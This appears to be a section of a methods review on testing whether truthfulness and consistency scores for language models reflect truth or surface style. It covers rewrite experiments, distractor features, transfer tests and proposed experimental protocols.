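Regression compares answers that differ in many ways, but can adjust only for the features a tester has measured. In a rewriting experiment, the tester changes the length or style of one answer, keeps its claims the same and scores it again. Both versions are equally true and answer the same question, so any change in the score must come from the rewriting.

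Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, apply this idea to reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They had GPT-4o rewrite the text, but it often changed more than they asked. When told to change only whether a film review started with a vowel, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which made starting with a consonant look like an advantage. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. Both rewrites were free of typos and scored −5.6, so the first letter made no difference.

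They also tested the method on length, using a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Length should hardly affect its classifications. They selected reviews so that the positive ones tended to be longer. A simple comparison of long and short reviews then suggested that length mattered, but the comparison of rewrites gave an effect near zero. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison also gave a much larger effect of length than the comparison of rewrites did. Some of the length bias reported for such models may therefore come from comparing answers that also differ in other ways.

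### A misleading hint, extra punctuation and a change of tense

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods that look for truth without labels can be distracted by something else. They used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second was true or false. They then picked one of the two solutions at random and added one of three features:

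- **Sycophancy.** The prompt said that the user wasn't sure, but that a professor had given a certain number as the answer. The number matched the chosen solution.
- **Punctuation.** The chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense.** The chosen solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

Because the choice was random, none of these features was linked to correctness, so a method that relied only on the added feature would be right half the time.

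| Method | How it decides what is true |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" on each claim separately |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Labels the claims, shows the model some of those labels as examples, labels the claims again, and repeats |
| CCS | Looks for a pattern in internal activity that gives a claim and its opposite confident, opposite verdicts |
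| PCA | Uses the direction in which the internal activity for "True" and "False" differs most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from labelled examples of an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers |
| Combined methods | Train one probe on both the CCS objective and the easy examples, or take a weighted vote of up to 256 probes |

Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's hint. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with altered punctuation, and most stayed within 2 points with altered tense.

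These losses give a rough estimate of how often a method follows the added feature. Suppose a method starts at 80% accuracy, then follows the feature on a share s of the problems and works as before on the rest. Its accuracy on that share falls from 80% to 50%, so it loses 30 × s points overall. A 10-point loss would then mean that it follows the feature on a third of the problems, and a 2-point loss on about one in fifteen.

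Bootstrapped prompting is the closest of these methods to a cross-question score, because the model takes its labels for other problems into account when it labels each claim. Canavan and colleagues used it instead of Wen and colleagues' search for mutually predictable labels, which takes more compute. Earlier work had found that the two methods produced labels of similar accuracy.

These results show a smaller effect of style than the headline loss suggests. The professor's hint adds to the prompt a claim about the answer, without changing either solution, and in ordinary text a professor's opinion is some evidence of what is true. The two features that changed only the wording of a solution did much less damage. Canavan and colleagues didn't test length.

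### Do the methods find whatever is most salient?

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most salient to the model, and that the professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation or tense. Two other datasets fit this explanation. One is LIAR, which contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes agreed more with the labels for political leaning than with those for correctness. Low accuracy alone would be unsurprising, because fact-checking political statements may be too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. The agreement with political leaning is stronger evidence, because the prompt wasn't about political leaning.

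Civil Comments is a dataset of comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred salience from the same results that salience is meant to explain. They could test it better by first measuring how prominent each feature is in the model's internal activity, then predicting which features would cause the largest losses.

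The remedies helped only in part. Ensembles resisted some of the distracting features but not all. A technique called Cluster-Norm, which groups similar examples and adjusts each group separately, did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the problems with the professor's hint. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that their scores varied equally made the results worse. These tests also give the unsupervised probes some advantage, because the researchers used the answer key to choose which end of each probe's scale means "true". The unsupervised methods don't determine this themselves.

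Canavan and colleagues also tested lopsided training sets, which could occur with real answers. When all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set, but when all the solutions were wrong, they did about as well or better. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences of computer commands were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe got an AUROC above 0.75 for detecting malicious sequences. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

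The other difficulty was questions with no factual answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which should get middling scores. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths solutions. This share would be 50% if both kinds of statement got the same spread of scores, and near 100% if only the maths solutions got confident verdicts. It was below 60% for every method that didn't use the correct labels, so a confident score was little guide to whether a statement could be true or false at all.

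### Larger changes to the wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. Classifiers that used the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. The AUROC fell as the wording became less probable to the model, even though the researchers trained new classifiers for each altered version.

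Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that detectors of lies a model was instructed to tell could drop to chance accuracy when the answers imitated styles such as pirate speech or poetry, but recovered after training on several styles. Neither experiment measured agreement between answers. But a reference model also needs to recognise true content to score coherence, so odd wording could make its scores less informative about truth.

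### Shorter answers get different truth labels

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how answer length affects truth labels rather than agreement scores. They shortened 138 correct answers from an average of 48.4 words to 15.6, keeping the core content. Automatic labelling wrongly marked 52.9% of the original answers as false, but 23.2% of the shortened ones.

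Word count alone may not explain the difference, because the cuts also removed details. Many labelling methods count even a true detail as an error if the short reference answer doesn't include it.

### The same facts, asked singly and in groups

A tester can also change the question and let the model write a new answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) presents a test called SLAQ. Models answered 3,000 factual questions one at a time, then answered the same questions in 600 groups of five, each on a single topic, such as the Punic Wars. Half the topics came from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half from rarely viewed ones. The researchers tested 16 models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, and a judge model labelled every answer.

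SLAQ counts a model's two answers about a fact as a match if both are right or both are wrong. For almost every model, the answers matched for 73% to 78% of the facts. Most mismatches were facts that the model got right when asked singly and wrong in a group. Two different wrong dates for the First Punic War would count as a match, so SLAQ doesn't measure whether the answers agree with each other.

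Some of the mismatch probably comes from the judge's errors. The judge agreed with a person on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its errors on the two formats were independent, exactly one of the two labels would be wrong for about 12% of the facts. Correcting for this would lower the estimated mismatch to between 13% and 19%.

The researchers also report a "signed alignment", the share of facts that a model got right in both formats minus the share it got wrong in both. It was negative for every model, and they call this their most critical finding. But it always equals

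accuracy on single questions + accuracy on grouped questions − 1,

so a negative value shows only that the model's average accuracy was below 50%.

Accuracy in the grouped answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Each group had a fixed order, so part of this drop may have occurred because the later questions were harder. Asking the same questions singly or rotating their order would test this. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) put several problems in each prompt and rotated them so that each appeared once in every position. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, grouping hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K (96.20% against 96.16%), but on AIME problems accuracy fell from 81.7% to 52.5%. The effect of grouping depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions.

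Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found an effect they call momentum. The chance of a correct answer rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this to mean that both success and error reinforce themselves within a response.

Differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60% of the facts right on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects the next. A run of correct answers then suggests that the topic is one of the easier ones. The chance that the next answer is correct is 50% after one correct answer and about 60% after four. It is about 33% after one wrong answer and 24% after three. These figures are close to the reported ones, even though no answer affects the next. Zhao and colleagues' experiment also gives reason to doubt that errors spread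 this way, because false details at the start of a biography hardly affected the accuracy of the rest.

SLAQ doesn't hold accuracy constant, because changing the question format also changes which answers are correct. It does show that question format isn't a neutral choice for testers. Five answers written together may get a different consistency score from five written separately, partly because the answers themselves differ.

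### A crossed rewrite design for related questions

To test a cross-question score, a tester needs a set of true answers and a set of false answers to the same related questions, such as those about the chemist, with each set written in several styles.

1. **Collect a true and a false set of answers for each group of questions.** Some false sets should contradict themselves, and others should fit together, as when every date is ten years late. Otherwise, the experiment could show that the score detects contradictions without showing that it detects falsehood. Mistakes that a model made in earnest are better than lies written on request.
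2. **Rewrite each set in four ways:** short and plain, short and templated, long and plain, and long and templated. The templated answers all open with the same stock phrase. The long versions may restate the question or use wordier phrasing, but they can't add facts.
3. **Pass every version through the rewriter the same number of times.** Following Reber and colleagues, the tester shouldn't compare an original with a rewrite, because the rewriter may also have tidied the text.
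4. **Check the meaning.** A person who doesn't know the purpose of the test lists the claims in each version and rejects any version that adds, drops or changes one. This check has to reject even true additions, although the same strictness would be a mistake in a truth label.
5. **Score all eight versions with the same reference model** and the same order of questions.

To study length, the tester averages the plain and templated versions, which leaves four cell means. Let TS and TL be the average scores of true answers in short and long form, and FS and FL those of false answers. Then

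- truth effect = [(TS + TL) − (FS + FL)] / 2
- length effect = [(TS + FS) − (TL + FL)] / 2
- interaction = (TS − FS) − (TL − FL).

A positive length effect means that short answers score higher. The interaction shows whether the gap between true and false answers depends on length. The table gives invented scores for four possible results.

| Score depends on | TS | TL | FS | FL | Truth effect | Length effect | Interaction |
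|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Length only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both, separately | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Truth, but only in short answers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If a tester had only natural answers, and the true ones were all short and the false ones all long, the tester would see only the cells for short true answers (TS) and long false answers (FL). These are 0.8 and 0.4 in three of the four rows. To tell those rows apart, the tester would need the other two cells, long true answers and short false ones.

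The same formulas work for templates, with plain and templated versions replacing the short and long ones. The tester should calculate the effects for each group of questions and then average over groups, because the eight versions of one group aren't independent evidence. If the truth effect varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test would need about 200 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1.

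For some scores, part of the result is predictable. Coherence tends to favour short answers, so it is useful to compare how much length and truth each affect the score. A score that extracts the years and checks only whether they fit together can't change with the wording unless the extraction fails.

### What a rewrite can change by accident

Small edits can alter a claim. Removing "probably" makes an answer more definite, and changing the tense can turn a past event into a prediction. A rewriter may also correct the errors in false answers. Kumar found that a model told to lie may still have given the correct answer in 29% to 41% of cases. Similar corrections during rewriting would shrink the truth effect, so the meaning check matters most for the false answers.

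Rewriting twice doesn't solve every problem. Reber and colleagues' proof assumes that the accidental changes are about the same in both directions, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. The first assumption could easily fail for length, since a rewriter may add details when it lengthens an answer and drop qualifications when it shortens one. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective.

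Unnatural wording is another risk, as with the ostrich sentence in Namjoo and colleagues' test. If the long versions sound padded, a reference model may give them low probabilities for their odd wording, and the tester could mistake this for an effect of length. Comparing the average probability per token of the short and long versions would catch some of these cases but not all, because Haller and colleagues found that translation made true and false statements harder to separate without making the text measurably less probable to the model.

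Padded answers also differ from ordinary long answers, which are often long because they contain more claims or because the model is uncertain. The crossed design removes both causes. It can show that a score doesn't depend on word count itself, but long answers could still agree less often in practice because the model had learned less about those topics.

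## Does the measure still work on new datasets and models?

In a transfer test, a tester fits or chooses a measure on one dataset or model and then uses it unchanged on another. Suppose a detector learns to call an answer true if it contains the word "no". It can do well on TruthfulQA, where negation is a clue to the right answer. GSM8K's answers are numbers, so the clue is missing and the detector should do no better than chance. If false answers in another dataset contained more negations than true ones, it should do worse than chance. A measure that detects truth should keep working on all three datasets.

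A measure of style can pass this test if both datasets contain the same cue, such as the tendency for shorter answers to be correct more often on many maths and multiple-choice questions. A measure of truth may also fail if the new questions are much harder, have fewer possible answers or lead models to make the same mistakes. A tester therefore needs to know which cues the two datasets share before drawing strong conclusions from the result.

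### A detector built on style

Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*. They measured 220 features of GPT-3's answers, such as the number of adjectives and the variety of the vocabulary, and trained a classifier to separate truthful from untruthful answers using only these features. A judge model labelled most of the TruthfulQA answers, and the researchers labelled by hand the answers to 500 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA.

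For Davinci, the largest of the four GPT-3 models, the detector was 75.6% accurate on TruthfulQA and 72.0% accurate on OpenBookQA. When Lee and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 23.5% and 26.1%. A detector trained on one size of GPT-3 worked about as well on the other sizes. They conclude that the stylistic signs of truthfulness can differ greatly between datasets.

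A simpler explanation may be that 642 of Davinci's 836 TruthfulQA answers were untruthful, so a program that labeled every answer untruthful would have been right 76.8% of the time.

| GPT-3 model | Calling every answer untruthful | Detector trained on the same model | Detectors trained only on other sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 69.1% | 69.1% | 67.5–68.0% |
| Babbage | 73.9% | 71.9% | 72.8–73.6% |
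| Curie | 76.4% | 78.7% | 76.1–76.4% |
| Davinci | 76.8% | 75.6% | 75.6–76.5% |

Curie was the only model on which the detector clearly beat labeling every answer untruthful, and no detector trained on other model sizes beat that baseline. The proportions in the test sets may have differed slightly from the overall counts, so the small gaps mean little. But most of the apparent transfer between models could arise because all four models gave mostly untruthful answers.

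### Reversed cues or different base rates?

An accuracy of about 25% could mean that features of true answers in one dataset were features of false answers in the other. It could also mean that the detector gave nearly every answer the same label. Only 23% of Davinci's TruthfulQA answers were truthful, so a detector that had learned from OpenBookQA to call nearly everything truthful would score about 23% on TruthfulQA. A detector trained on TruthfulQA that called everything untruthful would score about 25% on OpenBookQA if three-quarters of the answers there were truthful.

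Lee and colleagues don't give the label counts for OpenBookQA, so this remains an inference, though it fits their observation that the detector was often biased towards one label. The individual features were also only weakly related to truthfulness. The largest correlation they list is 0.163, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6 under a simple bell-curve model, or about 0.4 if the relationship were reversed. Many features together could have a stronger effect, but the leading features differed between the two datasets. Truthful answers tended to have more adjectives on TruthfulQA, and more varied vocabulary and fewer numerals on OpenBookQA.

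Balanced accuracy can distinguish between the two explanations. It is the average of a detector's accuracy on true answers and its accuracy on false ones. The table shows two hypothetical detectors on a dataset in which 25% of the answers are true.

| Detector | Right on true answers | Right on false answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every answer true | 100% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
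| Relies on a reversed cue | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

AUROC would also separate them, because a constant verdict gives every answer the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5. Lee and colleagues report only accuracy, so their experiment is equally weak evidence that style cues reverse between datasets and that they carry over between models.

### The same agreement on easier and harder questions

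Base rates also affect how a user should interpret agreement. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers answer each question once and counted how many gave the same answer. This measures agreement between models on one question, not cross-question consistency. The last two columns of the table follow from Liu's figures.

| Benchmark | Majority answer correct | Unanimous answers that were correct | Correct answers that were unanimous | Wrong answers that were unanimous |
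|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 98.5% | 95% | 52% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 88% | 10% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 76.9% | 27% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 70.2% | 74% | 26% |

A unanimous answer was far more likely to be correct on GSM8K than on GPQA, mostly because the models got nearly all the GSM8K problems right. Unanimity was stronger evidence of correctness on GPQA, where it was more than five times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, compared with less than twice as common on GSM8K. But a user who learned on GSM8K to trust unanimous answers would trust them too much on GPQA.

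Errors in the labels make the comparison rough. The unanimous errors on GSM8K cover 1.4% of the problems. Some may be mistakes in the answer key, since the rate is close to the 1.7% of problems on which Cobbe and colleagues' problem writers still disagreed. On GPQA, all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong only six times, and Liu found that two of those answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The grader may have rejected other correct answers too, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, got 63% of a GPQA sample right in Ding's test, compared with 36.9% for Liu's whole panel.

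A measure that tracks correctness on one subject can also track it much less well on another. Liu tested four verifiers, which are models trained to assess maths solutions. Their AUROC for separating correct from incorrect solutions was 0.74 to 0.86 on MATH-500, but three of them fell below 0.65 on GPQA. The verifiers may have learned mathematical checks that don't help with chemistry or biology, so the drop doesn't mean that their assessments of maths solutions were based on style.

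### Transferring a score or a trained model

Testing whether a score transfers means calculating it for answers in a new dataset and comparing it with that dataset's correctness labels. Some researchers instead use the score to choose training examples, then test the trained model on a new dataset. The model may improve because the chosen answers were true, or because it learned a useful format or a habit of working through problems. This method doesn't require calculating the score on the new dataset, so the result doesn't show whether the score would predict truth there.

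Liu ran an experiment of this kind with Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained only to predict text. The model generated eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems. For each problem, Liu kept up to two solutions whose final answer matched the consensus of three other models, and trained Qwen on them. For comparison, Liu also selected solutions by Qwen's own majority answer and by the answer key. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

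| Solutions kept if they matched | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consensus of three other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| Qwen's own majority answer | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| The answer key | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

Training on GSM8K therefore improved accuracy on a harder set of maths problems, and agreement worked nearly as well as true labels. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences between the three methods could be due to chance. The consensus of other models had a clearer advantage with an instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen. That model gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 when trained on the consensus, compared with 1.5 when trained on its own majority answers and 5.5 when trained on the answer key.

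Some of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement may have come from format. On GSM8K, the answer key produced the smallest gain, which would be surprising if only the correctness of the examples mattered. The instruction-trained version of the same model started at 76% on MATH-500, compared with 50.5% for the original, and none of the three methods, including the answer key, improved it. A model that has only learned to predict text may gain a lot just from seeing complete, tidy solutions. Training it on solutions of similar length and format, chosen without regard to their answers, would show how much of the gain comes from format.

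Qiu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to cross-question consistency. Llama 3.2 1B answered 100 GSM8K questions. As in their experiment on style, a program then had it rewrite answers while showing it its other answers, over 40 rounds. In preliminary runs, using the other answers every time sometimes pushed the model into a narrow and inaccurate pattern, so the researchers had it ignore the latest answers about half the time.

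With the best setting, accuracy on the 100 questions rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, averaged over 100 runs. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the answer key. In a separate experiment, accuracy also rose on 200 questions that the program had not used for optimisation, from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. These questions also came from GSM8K, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to another dataset.

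Format is again a possible explanation. Meta reports that the same model gets 44.4% on GSM8K, well above its starting accuracy in these experiments. The figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts and scoring differ, but they suggest that the model could already solve many of the problems it was getting wrong. Seeing its own worked solutions may have taught it to write out the steps and end with a number that the grading program could read. A tester could check this by showing the model examples with the same layout but wrong answers.

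### How controls change a result

Small changes in a transfer test can reverse its result. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested 15 ways to make trained models more truthful. One was an adapter, a small added component that changes the model's next-token probabilities. On Llama 3 8B, with training data that overlapped with TruthfulQA's test questions, the adapter seemed to raise the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 7.5 percentage points.

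Sun then applied six controls, which would be just as useful in a test of consistency.

| Control | What it guards against | Result for the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another dataset, HaluEval | Memorised test questions | Gain falls from 7.5 points to 1.0 |
| Several judge models and judge prompts | One judge's preferences | +1.0, −3.0 or −21.0 points, depending on the judge |
| Simple alternatives | Gains that need no training | Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3 gives +2.0 points |
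| Separate results for answers of similar length and for non-refusals | Changes of style | +0.5 and −2.2 points |
| Confidence intervals | Chance differences between questions | The interval includes zero |
| Three random seeds | Variation between runs | Scores vary by about 1.3 points |

Most of these results come from a sample of 100 questions. On all 817 questions, the score was 2.0 points lower with the adapter, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +1.1. The original gain did not appear on the full set, but because the interval includes zero, this doesn't show that the adapter made the model worse.

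Sun attributes much of the original gain to the overlap with the test questions. But another comparison with the same 27% overlap gave a loss of 1.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Chance may have contributed to both results. Sun calculates that 817 questions are enough to reliably detect a change of 4.8 points. With 200 questions, a test would reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more.

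The results also varied by model and dataset. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason before answering raised its score by 12.0 points on TruthfulQA, 19.4 on HaluEval and 5.6 on TriviaQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same instruction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.6 points but raised the HaluEval score by 29.5 and the TriviaQA score by 16.0. Someone who tested only Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA would have missed the gains in the other five cases.

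Another method, contrastive decoding, shows how a change of style could pass a transfer test. Applying it more strongly raised the share of truthful answers from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. Sun concludes that the method made the model more cautious, not better informed. Such caution could raise truthfulness scores on almost any dataset that counts refusals as truthful.

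These experiments tested ways of changing a model's answers, not measures of agreement between them. Evidence on cross-question scores covers fewer datasets. Wen and colleagues ran a separate search for each dataset. Neither they nor Qiu and colleagues tested a measure on HotpotQA, and Liu's seven benchmarks don't include it either.

### A transfer protocol

A direct test would be to fit a consistency measure on TruthfulQA and then apply it unchanged to GSM8K and HotpotQA.

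1. **Prepare linked questions.** For each main question in the three datasets, the tester writes the same number of related ones. The model answers each question separately and without supporting text.
2. **Label the main answers.** GSM8K needs only an exact match. For TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, two judge models from different developers label each answer, and people check a sample. The tester reports refusals separately.
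3. **Put the measurements on a common scale.** A typical GSM8K solution is much longer than a typical HotpotQA answer. The tester therefore takes the consistency score and the logarithm of length, subtracts each dataset's average and divides by its standard deviation. This doesn't require any labels.
4. **Fit two logistic regressions on TruthfulQA.** One uses only length, and the other uses length and consistency.
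5. **Freeze everything.** This includes the regression weights, the prompts, the reference model and the rule that higher consistency means an answer is more likely to be true. If the score turns out to point the wrong way on GSM8K, the tester reports that and doesn't reverse it.
6. **Test on GSM8K and HotpotQA.** The main result for each is the gain in AUROC from adding consistency to length, with a confidence interval from resampling whole groups of linked questions.
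7. **Refit both regressions on part of each new dataset** and test them on the rest. This shows whether a failure comes from the frozen weights or from the lack of a useful signal.

The last step matters because longer answers may be more often correct on one dataset and less often correct on another. TruthfulQA's true reference answers are slightly longer than its false ones, whereas shorter GSM8K solutions are more often correct. If a language model's own answers follow the same pattern, a length-only model fitted on TruthfulQA will do worse than chance on GSM8K, and adding almost anything to it will look like an improvement.

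Suppose consistency alone has an AUROC of 0.63 on GSM8K, and length alone has 0.65 when the regression knows that shorter is better. Suppose also that the TruthfulQA regression treats longer answers as better and gives consistency twice the weight of length. If length and consistency are unrelated among correct solutions and among wrong ones, a simple bell-curve model gives these AUROCs on GSM8K:

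| Predictors | Weights frozen from TruthfulQA | Weights refitted on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Length and consistency | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Gain from consistency | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The refitted gain of 0.04 is a fairer estimate of what consistency adds than the frozen models' gain of 0.20. Even with consistency included, the frozen model does worse than a length-only model fitted on GSM8K. A tester should also report the AUROC of consistency alone, which doesn't depend on the fitted weights.

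A model that uses only the surface features Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA would be a useful check on the transfer test. If that model also transfers to GSM8K and HotpotQA, the datasets share some of those features, and the consistency score's success on them would be weaker evidence that it measures truthfulness.

The answering model needs to produce enough correct and incorrect answers on each dataset. Liu's panel made only about 36 errors on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, so a weaker model would give a more precise result there. HotpotQA is much harder without supporting text. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 24.6% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 34.0%. They declined to answer about 15% and 12%, respectively, so the treatment of refusals could noticeably affect the result.

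A test of transfer between models keeps the detector's weights frozen and changes the model that writes the answers. The new model should also get new questions from the same dataset. Otherwise, the detector could do well by recognising which questions usually get wrong answers. This was possible in Lee and colleagues' test, where all four GPT-3 models answered the same TruthfulQA questions.
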